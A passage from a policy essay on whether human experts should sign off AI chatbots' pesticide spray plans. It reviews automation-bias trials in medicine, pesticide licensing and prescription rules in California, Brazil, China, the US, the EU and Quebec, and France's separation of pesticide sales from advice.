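Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that the requirement lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and lets the agency and vendor blame that person when the algorithm fails. In a 2025 interview quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, Green added that a practical reason for poor checking is that overseers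 often have many cases and a tight schedule.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

The obvious reply is that a poor reviewer still stops some errors. Whether this makes farmers safer depends on how many more of them use the AI because somebody signs its plans. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of bad plans, the number reaching fields stays the same when use grows by a factor of

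1 / (1 − *c*)

If reviewers catch 34% of errors, a rise in use of about 52% cancels the benefit of review, but if they catch 70%, use would have to more than triple. Green's objection is therefore strongest where reviewers catch few errors and their signature attracts many new users. It is somewhat weaker if those users would otherwise have followed worse advice.

Farming also differs from government in that farmers already use general chatbots without anyone's permission, whereas an agency can decide not to buy an algorithm. Abolishing sign-off would not take the chatbots away. The Swedish trial counters the broader claim that people can't work safely with AI, but it is also the kind of evidence Green wants before adoption, so it supports the proposal as much as it weakens the criticism.

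### What improves review

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly supports one remedy. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

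The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light probably accounted for much of the combined effect, since it showed doctors which cases to look at again. Checking an answer against other models also avoids relying on a model's confidence in its own answer. But models trained on similar material can make the same mistake, and a green light on a bad herbicide plan might be worse than no light.

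Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's, a remedy that Sterz and colleagues also discuss. This is not enough by itself. Chanda's doctors all answered first, yet when they believed that a citation supported a wrong AI answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they did so in 2 of 25. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. The cooperative could make an agronomist's early judgement more useful by sending every disagreement with the AI to a second agronomist, so that the first can't defer to the AI unnoticed.

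Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch AI errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, the best result of the three. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses barely support that.

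| AI output | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the AI's reasoning as without it. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to follow correct advice, and the advice was also correct slightly more often in that format. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not cancel the effect of biased advice. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but those gains could come from people being persuaded to follow the AI more often. A link to the product label would be more useful to an agronomist than a paragraph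 of reasoning, if she opens it and checks that the label covers the right crop.

Limiting reviewers' workload to give them more time doesn't solve the problem by itself. The doctors in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes a case and still accepted bad advice. The Swedish trial cut the workload without detecting fewer cancers, but it changed so much else that nobody can credit the result to the lighter load. The agronomist probably needs a limit before the other remedies can work, since she can't look up labels if she has 15 seconds a plan.

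In breast screening, adding a second reader raises cancer detection by about 6% to 15%. In theory, the gain can be larger. If two agronomists each catch 60% of bad plans and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If both read the same persuasive draft, they will tend to miss the same errors, and their combined rate falls towards 60%. The readers in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* therefore couldn't see the AI's assessment. When only the AI flagged a woman for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case.

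A second reviewer can also help when the first has seen the AI's draft. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, trainee doctors edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than summaries written by doctors. The senior doctors who read them afterwards found more errors in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The lighter editing reflected polish rather than accuracy, which is a reason to be wary of judging a farm chatbot by how little its reviewers change.

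The cooperative could test its own review by slipping known bad plans into the agronomist's queue and counting how many she refuses. The software would withdraw each one whatever she decided. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The medical experiments measured reviewers this way but did not test whether regular planting makes them more alert, though the agronomist should at least see bad plans more often. If she caught 21 of 30, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so the cooperative would need to keep testing for some time. At $30 a review, the first 30 would cost $900.

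## Pesticide laws that already require a licensed person

Even a reviewer who catches most errors can't help farmers who don't consult her. Pesticide laws already require a qualified person to be involved before some farmers can spray, though at different steps. California licenses the people who give advice, Brazil requires a signed prescription at the sale, and US federal law limits who may apply the most hazardous products. China relies mainly on pesticide shops, and the European Union on training. None of these rules was written for chatbots, and whether they cover AI advice depends largely on which step they regulate.

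### California's licensed advisers

California's *Food and Agricultural Code* defines an agricultural pest control adviser as anyone who offers a recommendation on an agricultural use of pesticides, claims to be an authority on such a use, or solicits services or sales for it. A *recommendation* is instruction or advice about "any particular application on any particular piece of property". Telling a grower to spray a herbicide on her north field is therefore a recommendation, unlike telling her that the herbicide kills broadleaf weeds.

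In California, nobody may act as an agricultural pest control adviser, or offer to, without a state licence. Most applicants need a science degree or two years of technical experience, plus a set amount of relevant coursework, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026). They must also score at least 70% on each of two exams, one on law and basic principles and the other on a specialism such as weeds or insects.

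Advisers must put every recommendation in writing and give the grower a signed, dated copy before the application. If the recommendation involves a pesticide, the dealer and the applicator also get copies. The document names the product, dose, pest, crop, location and area. It must also warn of any damage the adviser should reasonably have known the spraying could cause. The warning is therefore part of the plan itself, where Wu said he would have heeded one. The adviser keeps a copy for one year and must show it to the county agricultural commissioner on request.

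Under the state's enforcement manual, the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *PUE Program Standards Compendium Volume 1*, advisers have to state the grounds for treating and certify that they considered alternatives. Their warnings should cover things like nearby beehives, water and limits on what the grower can plant afterwards. The manual is less strict about signatures, and accepts any mark that identifies the adviser and was made by them or with their consent, including a printed name or licence number. Software could perhaps print a consenting adviser's number on hundreds of AI plans she had never read. An adviser can lose their licence if an inspector discovers a false statement in a recommendation.

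California's rule covers advice about pesticides, not spraying them. Growers deciding for their own land need no licence and, with some exceptions, no recommendation. They can send a spraying contractor a *work order* specifying what to apply and how. The contractor can raise concerns but cannot change the instructions. For products that require a permit, the work order must contain the same details as a recommendation, but the grower can supply them. A Californian in Wu's position could therefore copy a chatbot's plan into a work order and have a contractor carry it out without any licensed adviser seeing it, although the label and any permit conditions would still apply.

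### Is a chatbot's operator an adviser?

Software can't hold a licence, so the question is whether the company behind it is a "person" who "offers a recommendation". The company probably counts as a "person", because the same code uses the word for businesses too, defining a pesticide dealer as "any person, including any manufacturer, distributor, or retailer".

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation writes "individual" where the statute has "person", and the requirements for a degree, exams and in-person county registration are written for human beings. But the department allows a farm management firm to include pesticide recommendations in its service if the individual making them is a licensed adviser, on staff or under contract. By analogy, an AI company could offer spray plans if a licensed adviser made each recommendation.

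Whether a chatbot's answer is a recommendation depends on the conversation. A plan for a named field, with a product and a dose, fits the definition closely. Wu's plan is harder to classify because it covered a hundred mu of sesame but, as far as the news accounts show, did not identify the land. The code also excludes general summaries that don't specify a use against a named pest, provided they don't conflict with a registered label. That exclusion would not cover an answer that suggests using a soybean herbicide on sesame.

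A company could also qualify by claiming to be an authority, even if it never discussed a particular field. That fits an app sold as an "AI agronomist" better than a general chatbot with a small-print warning about errors.

A company's best defence is probably that a chatbot is like a reference book that the grower consults before deciding for himself. The department's position that people cannot give advice to themselves lends this some support. But unlike a book, a chatbot can prompt the grower for the size of his field and then write a plan for it. The department also describes licensing as protection against people who claim skills they lack, and a farmer needs that protection just as much when the advice comes from software.

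The wording seems to cover a tailored plan, but it is unclear whether the state would enforce it. The department's guidance on advisers, revised in March 2024, does not mention AI or software, and the department does not appear to have taken a public position on them since. It has addressed online pesticide sales, which require a dealer's licence even if the seller is outside California.

The cooperative in the earlier examples is a clearer case. The department requires a licensed adviser to sign recommendations that go outside a firm, and the cooperative's members are third parties because they farm their own land. If the cooperative operated in California, its agronomist would need a licence and would have to sign the chatbot's plans before members received them.

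### Brazil's agronomic prescription

Brazil's pesticide law, *Lei nº 14.785, de 27 de dezembro de 2023* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023), allows dealers to sell pesticides to users only on an agronomic prescription from a legally qualified professional, apart from exceptions set by regulation. In *Agronomic Recommendation Is a Tool for Managing Phytosanitary Risks in Brazil* (2025), Rangel, a former federal pesticide official, traces the prescription to a 1974 meeting of agronomists in Rio Grande do Sul, who modeled it on the medical prescription. Rangel says that a 1989 law provided for it and the 2023 law kept it.

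This is an approval step at purchase. The prescription lists the crop, area, location, product, quantity and method of application, so the dealer would have seen that the fomesafen was to be applied to sesame from the air. The prescription doesn't physically stop a farmer from putting herbicide left over from his soybeans on another crop, although he would be departing from it.

*Resolução nº 1.149, de 28 de março de 2025* (2025), from Confea, the federal council that regulates engineers and agronomists, allows only registered agronomists and forestry engineers to prescribe pesticides. They must first diagnose the problem by identifying the insect, disease or weed from signs or symptoms, with laboratory results if needed. This goes further than asking an expert to approve a finished plan. The resolution does not require a visit, but an agronomist who prescribes online must guarantee that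 the diagnosis is valid.

Agronomists may also prescribe before a pest appears, if technical data and the history of the area justify it. This helps farmers who have only a few days to spray, because they can buy the product in advance. The drawback is that the agronomist approves a treatment for weeds nobody has seen yet.

Confea and its regional councils can discipline an agronomist who prescribes without an adequate diagnosis, uses prescriptions for purely commercial purposes, or is negligent. The rule against purely commercial prescriptions matters because the agronomist who signs may work for the seller, a conflict of interest that Quebec has also faced. The resolution leaves the sanctions to the profession's ethics code and other existing rules. Under the 1966 law that governs the profession, the usual penalties for an ethics breach are a private warning or public censure.

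The pesticide law has heavier penalties. Fines run from R$2,000 to R$2 million and double for a repeat offence, and selling pesticides in breach of the law carries two to four years in prison. Enforcement is limited in some states. In Confea's *Súmula da 2ª RO da CCEAGRO* (2026), the minutes of an April 2026 meeting of agronomy coordinators, 16 regional councils reported 535 inspectors in total, from 4 in Acre to 120 in São Paulo. The councils also oversee engineers, and the Amazonas council said it concentrated on civil and electrical work.

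### Off-label prescriptions and a failed revision

Confea's resolution lets an agronomist prescribe a product *off-label*, here meaning against a pest not listed on the label. The agronomist takes full responsibility and must write a detailed justification. The prescription must also be consistent with the monograph that Anvisa, the health regulator, has approved for the crop, so the permission does not extend to new crops. The Chuzhou plan would therefore have been unlawful in Brazil, whatever the justification, unless Anvisa had approved fomesafen for sesame.

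The pesticide law has another way to allow pesticides on crops with too few approved products, which is the problem Chinese sesame growers face. The federal agriculture authority can extend the use of an existing product to such a crop after consulting the companies that hold the product's registration. The authority has 30 days to give its opinion. Farmers may then use the active ingredient if a qualified professional recommends it.

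In November 2025 the agronomy coordinators of the regional councils voted to abolish off-label prescribing. Confea's *Proposta CCEAGRO nº 11/2025* (2025) would have required agronomists to follow the label in full and made any departure from it a disciplinary offence. The coordinators argued that the 2023 law already requires this, and that Confea's job is to regulate professionals, not the use of pesticides.

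Rangel defends off-label prescribing because new pests can arrive before product labels cover them. Rangel's example is moniliasis, a cocoa disease that Brazil prepared for by studying products already authorised for other crops. This supports flexibility, but it fits the official extension route better than Confea's rule, because the products would be used on a new crop as well as against a new disease.

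According to the April 2026 minutes, Confea had shelved the revision and advised the coordinators to rework it or submit a new one, so the off-label rule was still in place then.

Brazil's professions also disagree about who may sign pesticide prescriptions. *Resolução nº 64, de 21 de outubro de 2025* (2025), from CFTA, the council for agricultural technicians, lets technicians prescribe too, citing rulings of the Superior Court of Justice, but forbids them to depart from the label. A technician could therefore be disciplined for an off-label prescription that an agronomist could lawfully write. A government decree implementing the 2023 law might settle some of this, but a speaker at a mid-2026 hearing of the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, complained that the executive had still not issued one.

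### AI advice under the Brazilian rules

A Brazilian farmer can ask a chatbot for a plan without breaking these rules, but still needs a prescription to buy the pesticides. The prescription requirement therefore works whether or not the law treats the chatbot as an adviser. This is an advantage over California's rule, which depends on how the law classifies the source of the advice.

The chatbot's operator might also be practising agronomy illegally. The 1966 law applies to any "natural or legal person", so it covers companies. *Decisoes n. 982 a 1010 2026 da 581a RO da CEA* (2026), from Crea-MS, the regional council in Mato Grosso do Sul, cites that provision in the case of a man accused of preparing a technical plan for livestock finance without a qualified professional. To apply it to a chatbot, a council would have to decide that automated advice is work reserved for professionals.

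The councils have only begun to discuss this. At the April 2026 meeting, Sergipe's council raised farm advice by AI. A town in Bahia had also asked whether it was legal to provide farm advisory services online. The coordinators said that advisers often work almost entirely online already, and they sent the question for further study.

A more immediate concern is an agronomist or technician who signs what the AI has written. The most useful guidance comes from CFTA, which wrote it for remote prescribing in general. It recommends knowing the farm beforehand, collecting photographs tagged with their location, recording how the diagnosis was made, and not relying solely on the user's verbal description, which is usually most of what a chat log contains. Most of these steps are recommendations, but technicians must limit remote prescribing to cases where the lack of a visit does not compromise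 safety or pest control.

### China's duty on the dealer

China's Regulations on Pesticide Administration, which the government rewrote in 2017, place the main duty on the seller. Article 27 requires dealers to ask buyers about the pest problem, recommend products on a scientific basis and, if necessary, inspect the field. Dealers must also explain correctly which crops the product is for, how to apply it and at what dose. Licensed dealers need staff with a relevant vocational qualification or at least 56 hours of training, far less than California requires of its advisers.

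If Wu bought the fomesafen from a shop, this rule should have protected him. A seller who explained the permitted uses would have had to mention soybeans. But the rule doesn't require a signature or a prescription. The dealer has to record the product, quantity, buyer and date, and an inspector couldn't tell from those details whether anyone had asked about the crop.

An online pesticide shop with its own chatbot is a dealer, so it must recommend products properly whatever technology it uses. This duty does not extend to a chatbot company that sells no pesticides. Farmers must also keep to the uses on the label, so an unapproved use is unlawful even if it was part of a chatbot's plan.

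### Certified applicators in the United States

US federal law allows only certified applicators, and people they directly supervise, to apply pesticides classified as *restricted-use*, but it has no general licence for pesticide advisers. The supervisor doesn't always have to be present but must be available when needed. Farmers can become certified as private applicators for land they own or rent, usually by training or an exam. According to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation, dealers in the state must get a copy of the buyer's certification or a signed statement before selling a restricted-use product.

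The rule applies regardless of who wrote the spray plan. But it requires only one qualified person, so a certified farmer can follow a chatbot's plan without anyone else reading it. His certification should at least mean that he knows how to read a label.

The Environmental Protection Agency restricts pesticides mainly because of the danger to people, wildlife and water, and not usually because they could harm the user's own crop. It has also restricted some uses of dicamba, a herbicide known for drifting onto neighbours' crops.

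A separate federal rule covers all pesticides and forbids any use inconsistent with the label. It generally lets a farmer treat a pest that the label doesn't list if the label lists the crop. Brazil allows much the same, but only with an agronomist's written justification.

### Training in the European Union

The EU's 2009 directive on the sustainable use of pesticides requires member states to give professional users, distributors and advisers access to training and to run a certification system. Shops must have trained staff available at the time of sale to answer questions about use and risks. They may sell products authorised for professional use only if the buyer has a certificate. A 2022 proposal would have required professional users to consult an independent adviser at least once a year, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2024.

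The directive defines an adviser as a person who "has acquired adequate knowledge" and advises on pest management professionally or as a commercial service. This definition fits AI poorly because a chatbot isn't a person who has acquired knowledge, although the company that provides it may well be offering a commercial service, even if it is free. Read literally, the definition leaves out the least qualified sources of advice, though national laws may define advisers more broadly. A certified farmer can usually buy a product and follow a chatbot's plan without an expert's approval, as in the United States.

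| Place | Who must be qualified | At what moment | Which products | Is free AI advice to a farmer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | the adviser | before giving a recommendation | pesticides for agricultural use | unsettled, but a plan for a named field fits the wording |
| Brazil | the prescriber | before the sale | pesticides sold to users, with exceptions | the advice is unsettled, but the purchase needs a prescription |
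| China | the dealer's staff | at the sale | agricultural pesticides | no, unless the provider also sells pesticides |
| United States (federal) | the applicator or a supervisor | at the application | restricted-use products | no |
| European Union | advisers, sellers' staff and professional users | before certification, and again at the sale | mainly products for professional use | probably not, though national law may differ |

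## What happened when Quebec required an agronomist's signature

The Canadian province of Quebec requires a prescription for only a few farm pesticides, while Brazil requires one for almost all of them. But Quebec's environment ministry (MELCC until 2022, now MELCCFP) has published figures on who signed the prescriptions, what the signers left out and how much pesticide farmers bought, so Quebec is one of the few places where outsiders can see what a sign-off rule did.

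### The justification and the prescription

The original rule covered five pesticides that the government considers especially risky to health or the environment. Atrazine is a herbicide for maize, and chlorpyrifos is an insecticide used mainly on vegetables. Clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam are neonicotinoids, insecticides that growers either spray or buy as a coating on seed. The rule took effect for atrazine in March 2018 and for coated seed that September. It took effect for chlorpyrifos and the other uses of neonicotinoids on 1 April 2019, according to MELCC's *Nouvelles exigences réglementaires relatives aux pesticides* (2019).

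A farmer who wanted one of these products had to consult an agronomist first. MELCC's *La justification agronomique*, a progress report on the first four years, describes the procedure. The agronomist analysed the situation and, if the pesticide was essential, wrote a *justification* giving the reasons. If the farmer needed to buy the product, the agronomist also wrote a *prescription* for the seller.

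The justification had 23 required items. Seven were "fundamental", because they helped the agronomist judge whether the field needed the pesticide and whether a less risky option would work. Ministry inspectors collected justifications from farms. They sent one to the Ordre des agronomes du Québec, the professional order that licenses agronomists, if one fundamental item or any three items were missing or incomplete.

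The seller can check that a prescription covers the product and has not expired, but not whether the field needs spraying. Quebec also forbids farmers to apply the product without a prescription, so they need one even for herbicide left over from last year. Only an inspection would reveal that a farmer had broken this rule.

In April 2025 the government dropped the justification, so the agronomist no longer has to write down why the field needs the pesticide or which alternatives she considered. The agriculture ministry's announcement, MAPAQ's *Compétitivité des entreprises agricoles* (2025), describes the change as one of seven measures to cut farmers' paperwork, which together should save farms nearly $30 million a year. The prescription is still compulsory. MELCCFP's *Information required for an agronomic prescription* (2025) lists its contents, chiefly the names of the farmer and agronomist,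 the parcel, crop, product and quantity, an expiry date and a signature. The agronomist is still supposed to analyse the situation, according to Gouvernement du Québec's *Understanding agronomic prescription*, and each prescription covers a single crop for at most a year.

The government has also widened the rule, and since August 2025 farmers have needed a prescription for seed of eight crops, including maize and soybean, if it is coated with any conventional insecticide. *Rappel réglementaire en matière de pesticides*, a ministry presentation to beekeepers (Fadous, 2025), describes these changes. Farmers must still record their reasons for each application in a register, so there is some record of the reasoning, though in the farmer's own words.

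Nearly every pesticide used on farmed shoreline needs an agronomist's approval, but Gouvernement du Québec's *Règlement modifiant le Code de gestion des pesticides* (2025) reproduces an exception for emergencies. A farmer could spray an insecticide or fungicide before the paperwork was ready if an agronomist had first judged it the best way to save the crop quickly. The paperwork had to follow within two working days.

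Quebec would have required Wu to get a prescription for thiamethoxam, one of his two insecticides, but not for fomesafen, the herbicide that probably killed the sesame. An agronomist who saw the whole plan might have noticed the herbicide, but Wu could have shown her only the part that needed her signature.

### Fuller forms

| Year | Justifications inspected | Sent to the order | Sellers' agronomists with a document sent | Other agronomists with a document sent |
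|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43 | 74% | 17 of 21 | 2 of 5 |
| 2019 | 204 | 63% | 67 of 83 | 18 of 41 |
| 2020 | 105 | 46% | 22 of 36 | 16 of 42 |
| 2021 (preliminary) | 29 | 24% | 4 of 13 | 3 of 9 |

The share of defective justifications fell by two-thirds from 2018 to 2021. The samples are small, so the true 2021 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 42%. Even 42% is well below the 2018 figure, so the forms almost certainly improved.

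Some of the fall reflects a change in which agronomists the inspectors checked. Pesticide sellers employed 81% of those checked in 2018 but only 46% in 2020, and at first their agronomists had more defective documents than the others. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of agronomists with a defective document fell from 69% to 49%. With the 2019 mix of employers, it would have fallen to about 54%, so roughly three-quarters of that year's improvement remains after this adjustment. Nearly all of the remaining improvement came from the sellers' agronomists. The share hardly changed among the others, most of whom work for farmer-run advisory clubs.

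In the first year, MELCC's *Pesticides d'usage agricole les plus à risque* (2019) found that agronomists documented alternatives to atrazine poorly. By 2021 they were completing 21 of the 23 items very well, but the analysis of possible interventions, the most important item and the weakest, was still missing or incomplete in 24% of cases. If that figure refers to 2021 alone, those cases account for every document sent to the order that year.

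MELCC says its inspectors checked whether the required elements were present and did not judge the agronomists' work. An agronomist could therefore fill in all 23 items and still prescribe a pesticide that the field didn't need. The order looked further into some cases, opening 187 investigations by March 2021. It had closed 78 with firm warnings and referred 34 to its inspection committee, and 75 were still open. Under a separate programme of professional inspections, it had inspected 177 agronomists who sign justifications, three of whom had to stop prescribing until they passed further training.

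### Lower sales of the listed products

MELCCFP's *Bilan des ventes de pesticides au Québec* (2025) gives retail sales up to 2023, in kilograms of active ingredient.

| Year | Atrazine | Chlorpyrifos | Neonicotinoid sprays | Neonicotinoids on seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35,797 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2019 | 19,862 | 5,943 | 3,035 | 626 |
| 2020 | 5,579 | 5,558 | 2,904 | 165 |
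| 2021 | 5,098 | 4,047 | 2,191 | 167 |
| 2022 | 2,838 | 1,714 | 1,937 | 202 |
| 2023 | 3,027 | 615 | 1,416 | 200 |

Atrazine sales fell 84% between 2018 and 2020, and by 2023 they were down 92%. The steepest drop came in 2020, when, according to CNW's *Publication de l'édition 2020 du Bilan des ventes de pesticides au Québec*, the pandemic disrupted some pesticide supplies. But sales stayed low afterwards, so the pandemic can't be the main explanation.

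The rule probably caused some of the fall in atrazine sales, though nobody can say how much. Sales had already been falling for several years before the rule began in 2018, and then they fell faster. The drop was even larger in wholesale figures, from 138,378 kg in 2017 to 4,466 kg in 2023, but some dealers may have stocked up in 2017 because they knew the rule was coming, which would exaggerate it. Without a similar province that had no rule, it is hard to separate the effect of requiring a signature from the effects of publicity, subsidised advice and growers' own plans to give up an old herbicide.

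The rule deserves less credit for chlorpyrifos, because Health Canada, the federal health department, banned its sale from December 2022 and its use a year later. The use of seed coated with neonicotinoids changed most. It fell from all of Quebec's maize and half its soybeans in 2015 to an estimated 2% and 1% in 2019, and practically none in 2023.

### Did growers switch to something else?

The sales report shows some signs that growers switched from atrazine to other herbicides. Wholesalers sold 17,905 kg of mesotrione, another maize herbicide, in 2018 and 32,945 kg in 2023, a rise of 84%. Growers use mesotrione at roughly a tenth of the dose of atrazine, so the extra 15 tonnes could treat about as large an area as 150 tonnes of atrazine.

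But that comparison depends heavily on the starting year, because 2018 was a low year for mesotrione. In the ministry's index of environmental risk, which weights sales by toxicity, mesotrione contributed 3.7 points in 2017, 2.3 in 2018 and 4.3 in 2023. Measured from 2017, the last year before the rule, the rise is only about 16%. Bicyclopyrone, a newer maize herbicide, rose from 0.2 points to 1.5 over the same period, but a new product would probably have gained customers even without the rule.

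Insecticides show a similar pattern. Sales of cyantraniliprole, which can replace some uses of neonicotinoids, nearly tripled between 2018 and 2023, but in 2022 they were back at the 2018 level. Among the listed products, sales of clothianidin sprays fell from 2,030 kg in 2019 to 78 kg in 2023, while sales of thiamethoxam sprays rose from 774 kg to 1,295 kg. For seed, the original rule covered only neonicotinoids, so until the 2025 extension growers could plant seed coated with other insecticides without an agronomist's signature.

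Total pesticide sales for crops fell from 3.96 million kg in 2017 to 3.35 million in 2018, but were back up to 3.75 million in 2023. Environmental risk per hectare was 3% above its 2006–2008 level in 2017 and 11% above it in 2023, which MELCCFP attributes to fungicides. The rule could hardly have changed total sales much, since atrazine made up only about 3.5% of them even in 2017. A rule that covers only a few products can reduce sales of those products without affecting most of a farm's spraying.

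### Did agronomists make better decisions?

Lower sales don't show that agronomists were catching bad decisions. Atrazine sales fell because agronomists wrote fewer prescriptions, 1,530 in 2018 and 832 in 2019. Sales per prescription hardly changed, at 23.4 kg and 23.9 kg. Agronomists may have refused more requests or talked growers into alternatives, but growers may instead have stopped asking because another herbicide needed no appointment or form.

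If growers just stopped asking for prescriptions, the signature requirement worked by being inconvenient. That can be good policy for a pesticide the government wants farmers to use less, even if no agronomist ever refuses to sign. But inconvenience would have done little for Wu, who needed someone to notice that a product was wrong for his crop. Experts reviewing AI advice have to catch errors of that kind. Quebec's figures don't show whether the agronomists would have caught them, because the ministry counted the prescriptions they signed but not the requests they refused or the mistakes they corrected.

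About 130 agronomists prescribed atrazine in 2018, and fifteen of them produced nearly half of the documents, or about 50 each. Even if they did all of this in the eight weeks around maize planting, each would have produced about six a week, which leaves time to review each case properly. However, one agronomist's bad habit could affect about 50 farms.

A better test would be to give independent agronomists a sample of past cases, without the original decisions, and count how often they would have prescribed the same thing. The old justifications would have made this easier because they recorded the reasoning. With only the prescription, a reviewer would have to reconstruct the case from the farmer's register and any notes the agronomist kept.

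### Who employed the agronomists

About 60% of Quebec's 435 agronomists in crop protection worked for companies that sell pesticides. Agronomists at these companies wrote 94% of the prescriptions in 2018 and 80% in 2019. The drop is not clear evidence of progress, because the 2018 figure covers only atrazine and the 2019 figure covers a different set of products.

| Product, 2019 | Prescriptions | Share by sellers' agronomists |
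|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | 832 | 88% |
| Seed coated with neonicotinoids | 637 | 84% |
| Neonicotinoid sprays | 337 | 69% |
| Chlorpyrifos | 157 | 45% |

For atrazine alone, the sellers' share fell from 94% to 88%, so more than half of the apparent drop came from adding products that other agronomists prescribed more often. The chlorpyrifos figure is also a reason not to treat prescription counts as a measure of bias. Agronomists outside the sales companies wrote most of the prescriptions for it, perhaps because vegetable growers, who used the product, relied more on advisory clubs.

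In March 2019 the agriculture committee of Quebec's National Assembly (CAPERN) opened an inquiry into pesticides on its own initiative, after Louis Robert, a government agronomist, exposed the industry's influence on research. The committee's report, *Examiner les impacts des pesticides sur la santé publique et l'environnement* (2020), records conflicting testimony about agronomists who work for pesticide sellers. Some witnesses said that an agronomist's employer makes no difference to the quality of the advice, and that sellers' agronomists know the products best. Others answered that advisers cannot avoid a potential conflict of interest when their employer rewards sales, and cited studies in which advisers with ties to sellers recommended pesticides more often. These studies suggest that such ties influence advice, but growers who expect to spray may also choose to buy their advice from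 a seller, which could explain some of the difference.

Witnesses also complained that some sellers included the agronomist's fee in the price of the pesticide, which made their advice look free next to an advisory club's itemised bill. Several witnesses wanted a clear separation between selling pesticides and prescribing them. The committee recommended only that the government revise the agronomists' code of ethics and clarify what independence means.

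Quebec then required agronomists to disclose their interests rather than separating advice from sales. Since March 2021 they have had to declare their interests when they register with the order each year, and from March 2022 invoices had to show their fees separately. Agronomists must also complete 40 hours of training every two years, including four on ethics and professional practice. The government pays 85% of the cost of advice on integrated pest management, which combines chemical and non-chemical control, and about 4,000 farms a year used this programme. The dispute continues. *Notre guide spécial élection provinciale* (2026), from Vigilance OGM, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, contrasts agronomists with Quebec's doctors, who do not sell the drugs they prescribe.

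Disclosure lets a farmer discount biased advice only if he knows how biased it is and has someone else to ask. The order offers a different kind of protection. A 2022 article published by the Association française d'agronomie argues that membership makes an agronomist independent even of her employer, because she can cite her duty to the public when she refuses an improper instruction. That helps when she is openly told to break the rules, but probably less against a sales target or a habit of recommending the company's own products first.

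### France separated sales from advice, then relented

France tried the stricter remedy. A farm and food law of October 2018 and an ordinance of April 2019 barred companies that sell pesticides from also advising on their use from 1 January 2021. Limits on shareholding stopped sellers from owning advisory firms. Farmers also had to get "strategic" advice on reducing pesticide use twice every five years, generally as a condition of renewing their pesticide certificate. Sellers still had to explain a product's target, dose and risks at the time of sale.

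Supporters argued that a cooperative that earns money on every container has a reason to recommend one, and that farmers can't easily tell when this has influenced the advice. Critics replied that the sellers' staff were the people who knew the fields, and that separating sales from advice would leave many farmers with nobody to ask.

The first evaluation supported the critics' view of how the reform worked in practice. Two members of France's National Assembly, Stéphane Travert and Dominique Potier, reported in July 2023 that it was falling well short of its aims. Few farmers had received the strategic advice, there were too few independent advisers, and some sellers' staff kept giving advice verbally. This spoken advice was arguably worse than the old arrangement because it left no record to check.

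A law of August 2025 then made the strategic advice optional and let distributors advise farmers again, but kept the ban for pesticide manufacturers. Supporters said it would restore practical help and remove a burden on farms. Opponents said it brought back the conflict of interest before independent advice had time to develop.

Neither side can prove its case from pesticide sales. French sales rose 8% in 2024, while the separation was still in force, according to DRAAF Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026), a regional agriculture office. But fungicides led the increase, rising 22%, and 2024 was very wet, which favours crop diseases. Sales of the substances of greatest concern for health, including those that can cause cancer, fell 14% in the same year. Testing the separation would require comparing the advice similar farms received with and without it.

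France's ban on sellers giving advice is better evidence about the supply of independent agronomists than about sellers' bias. Such a ban removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't increase the number of independent agronomists or pay for them. Quebec paid for independent advice but let sellers' agronomists keep prescribing, and most prescriptions still came from sellers.

### AI advice from companies that sell inputs

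A pesticide seller that offers farmers a chatbot has the same conflict of interest as one that employs an agronomist. It also has a strong reason to avoid disasters like the one in Chuzhou, because if a crop died it would lose a customer and might have to pay compensation. The Whitetail Institute's agronomist, for example, told a customer not to spray the company's own herbicide on his sorghum. A seller's bias is therefore more likely to lead to unnecessary spraying or a preference for its own more expensive brand, and automated label checks would catch neither.

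A chatbot can be biased toward sales even if the company doesn't intend it. If the chatbot can search only the seller's catalogue, it can't recommend a rival's cheaper product, and it may seldom recommend hoeing or waiting a week. The company might also tune it on past sales, or judge it by how many conversations end in a purchase. A human agronomist under the same pressure can at least appeal to her professional order, whereas a chatbot has no licence to protect and no standing to refuse its owner.

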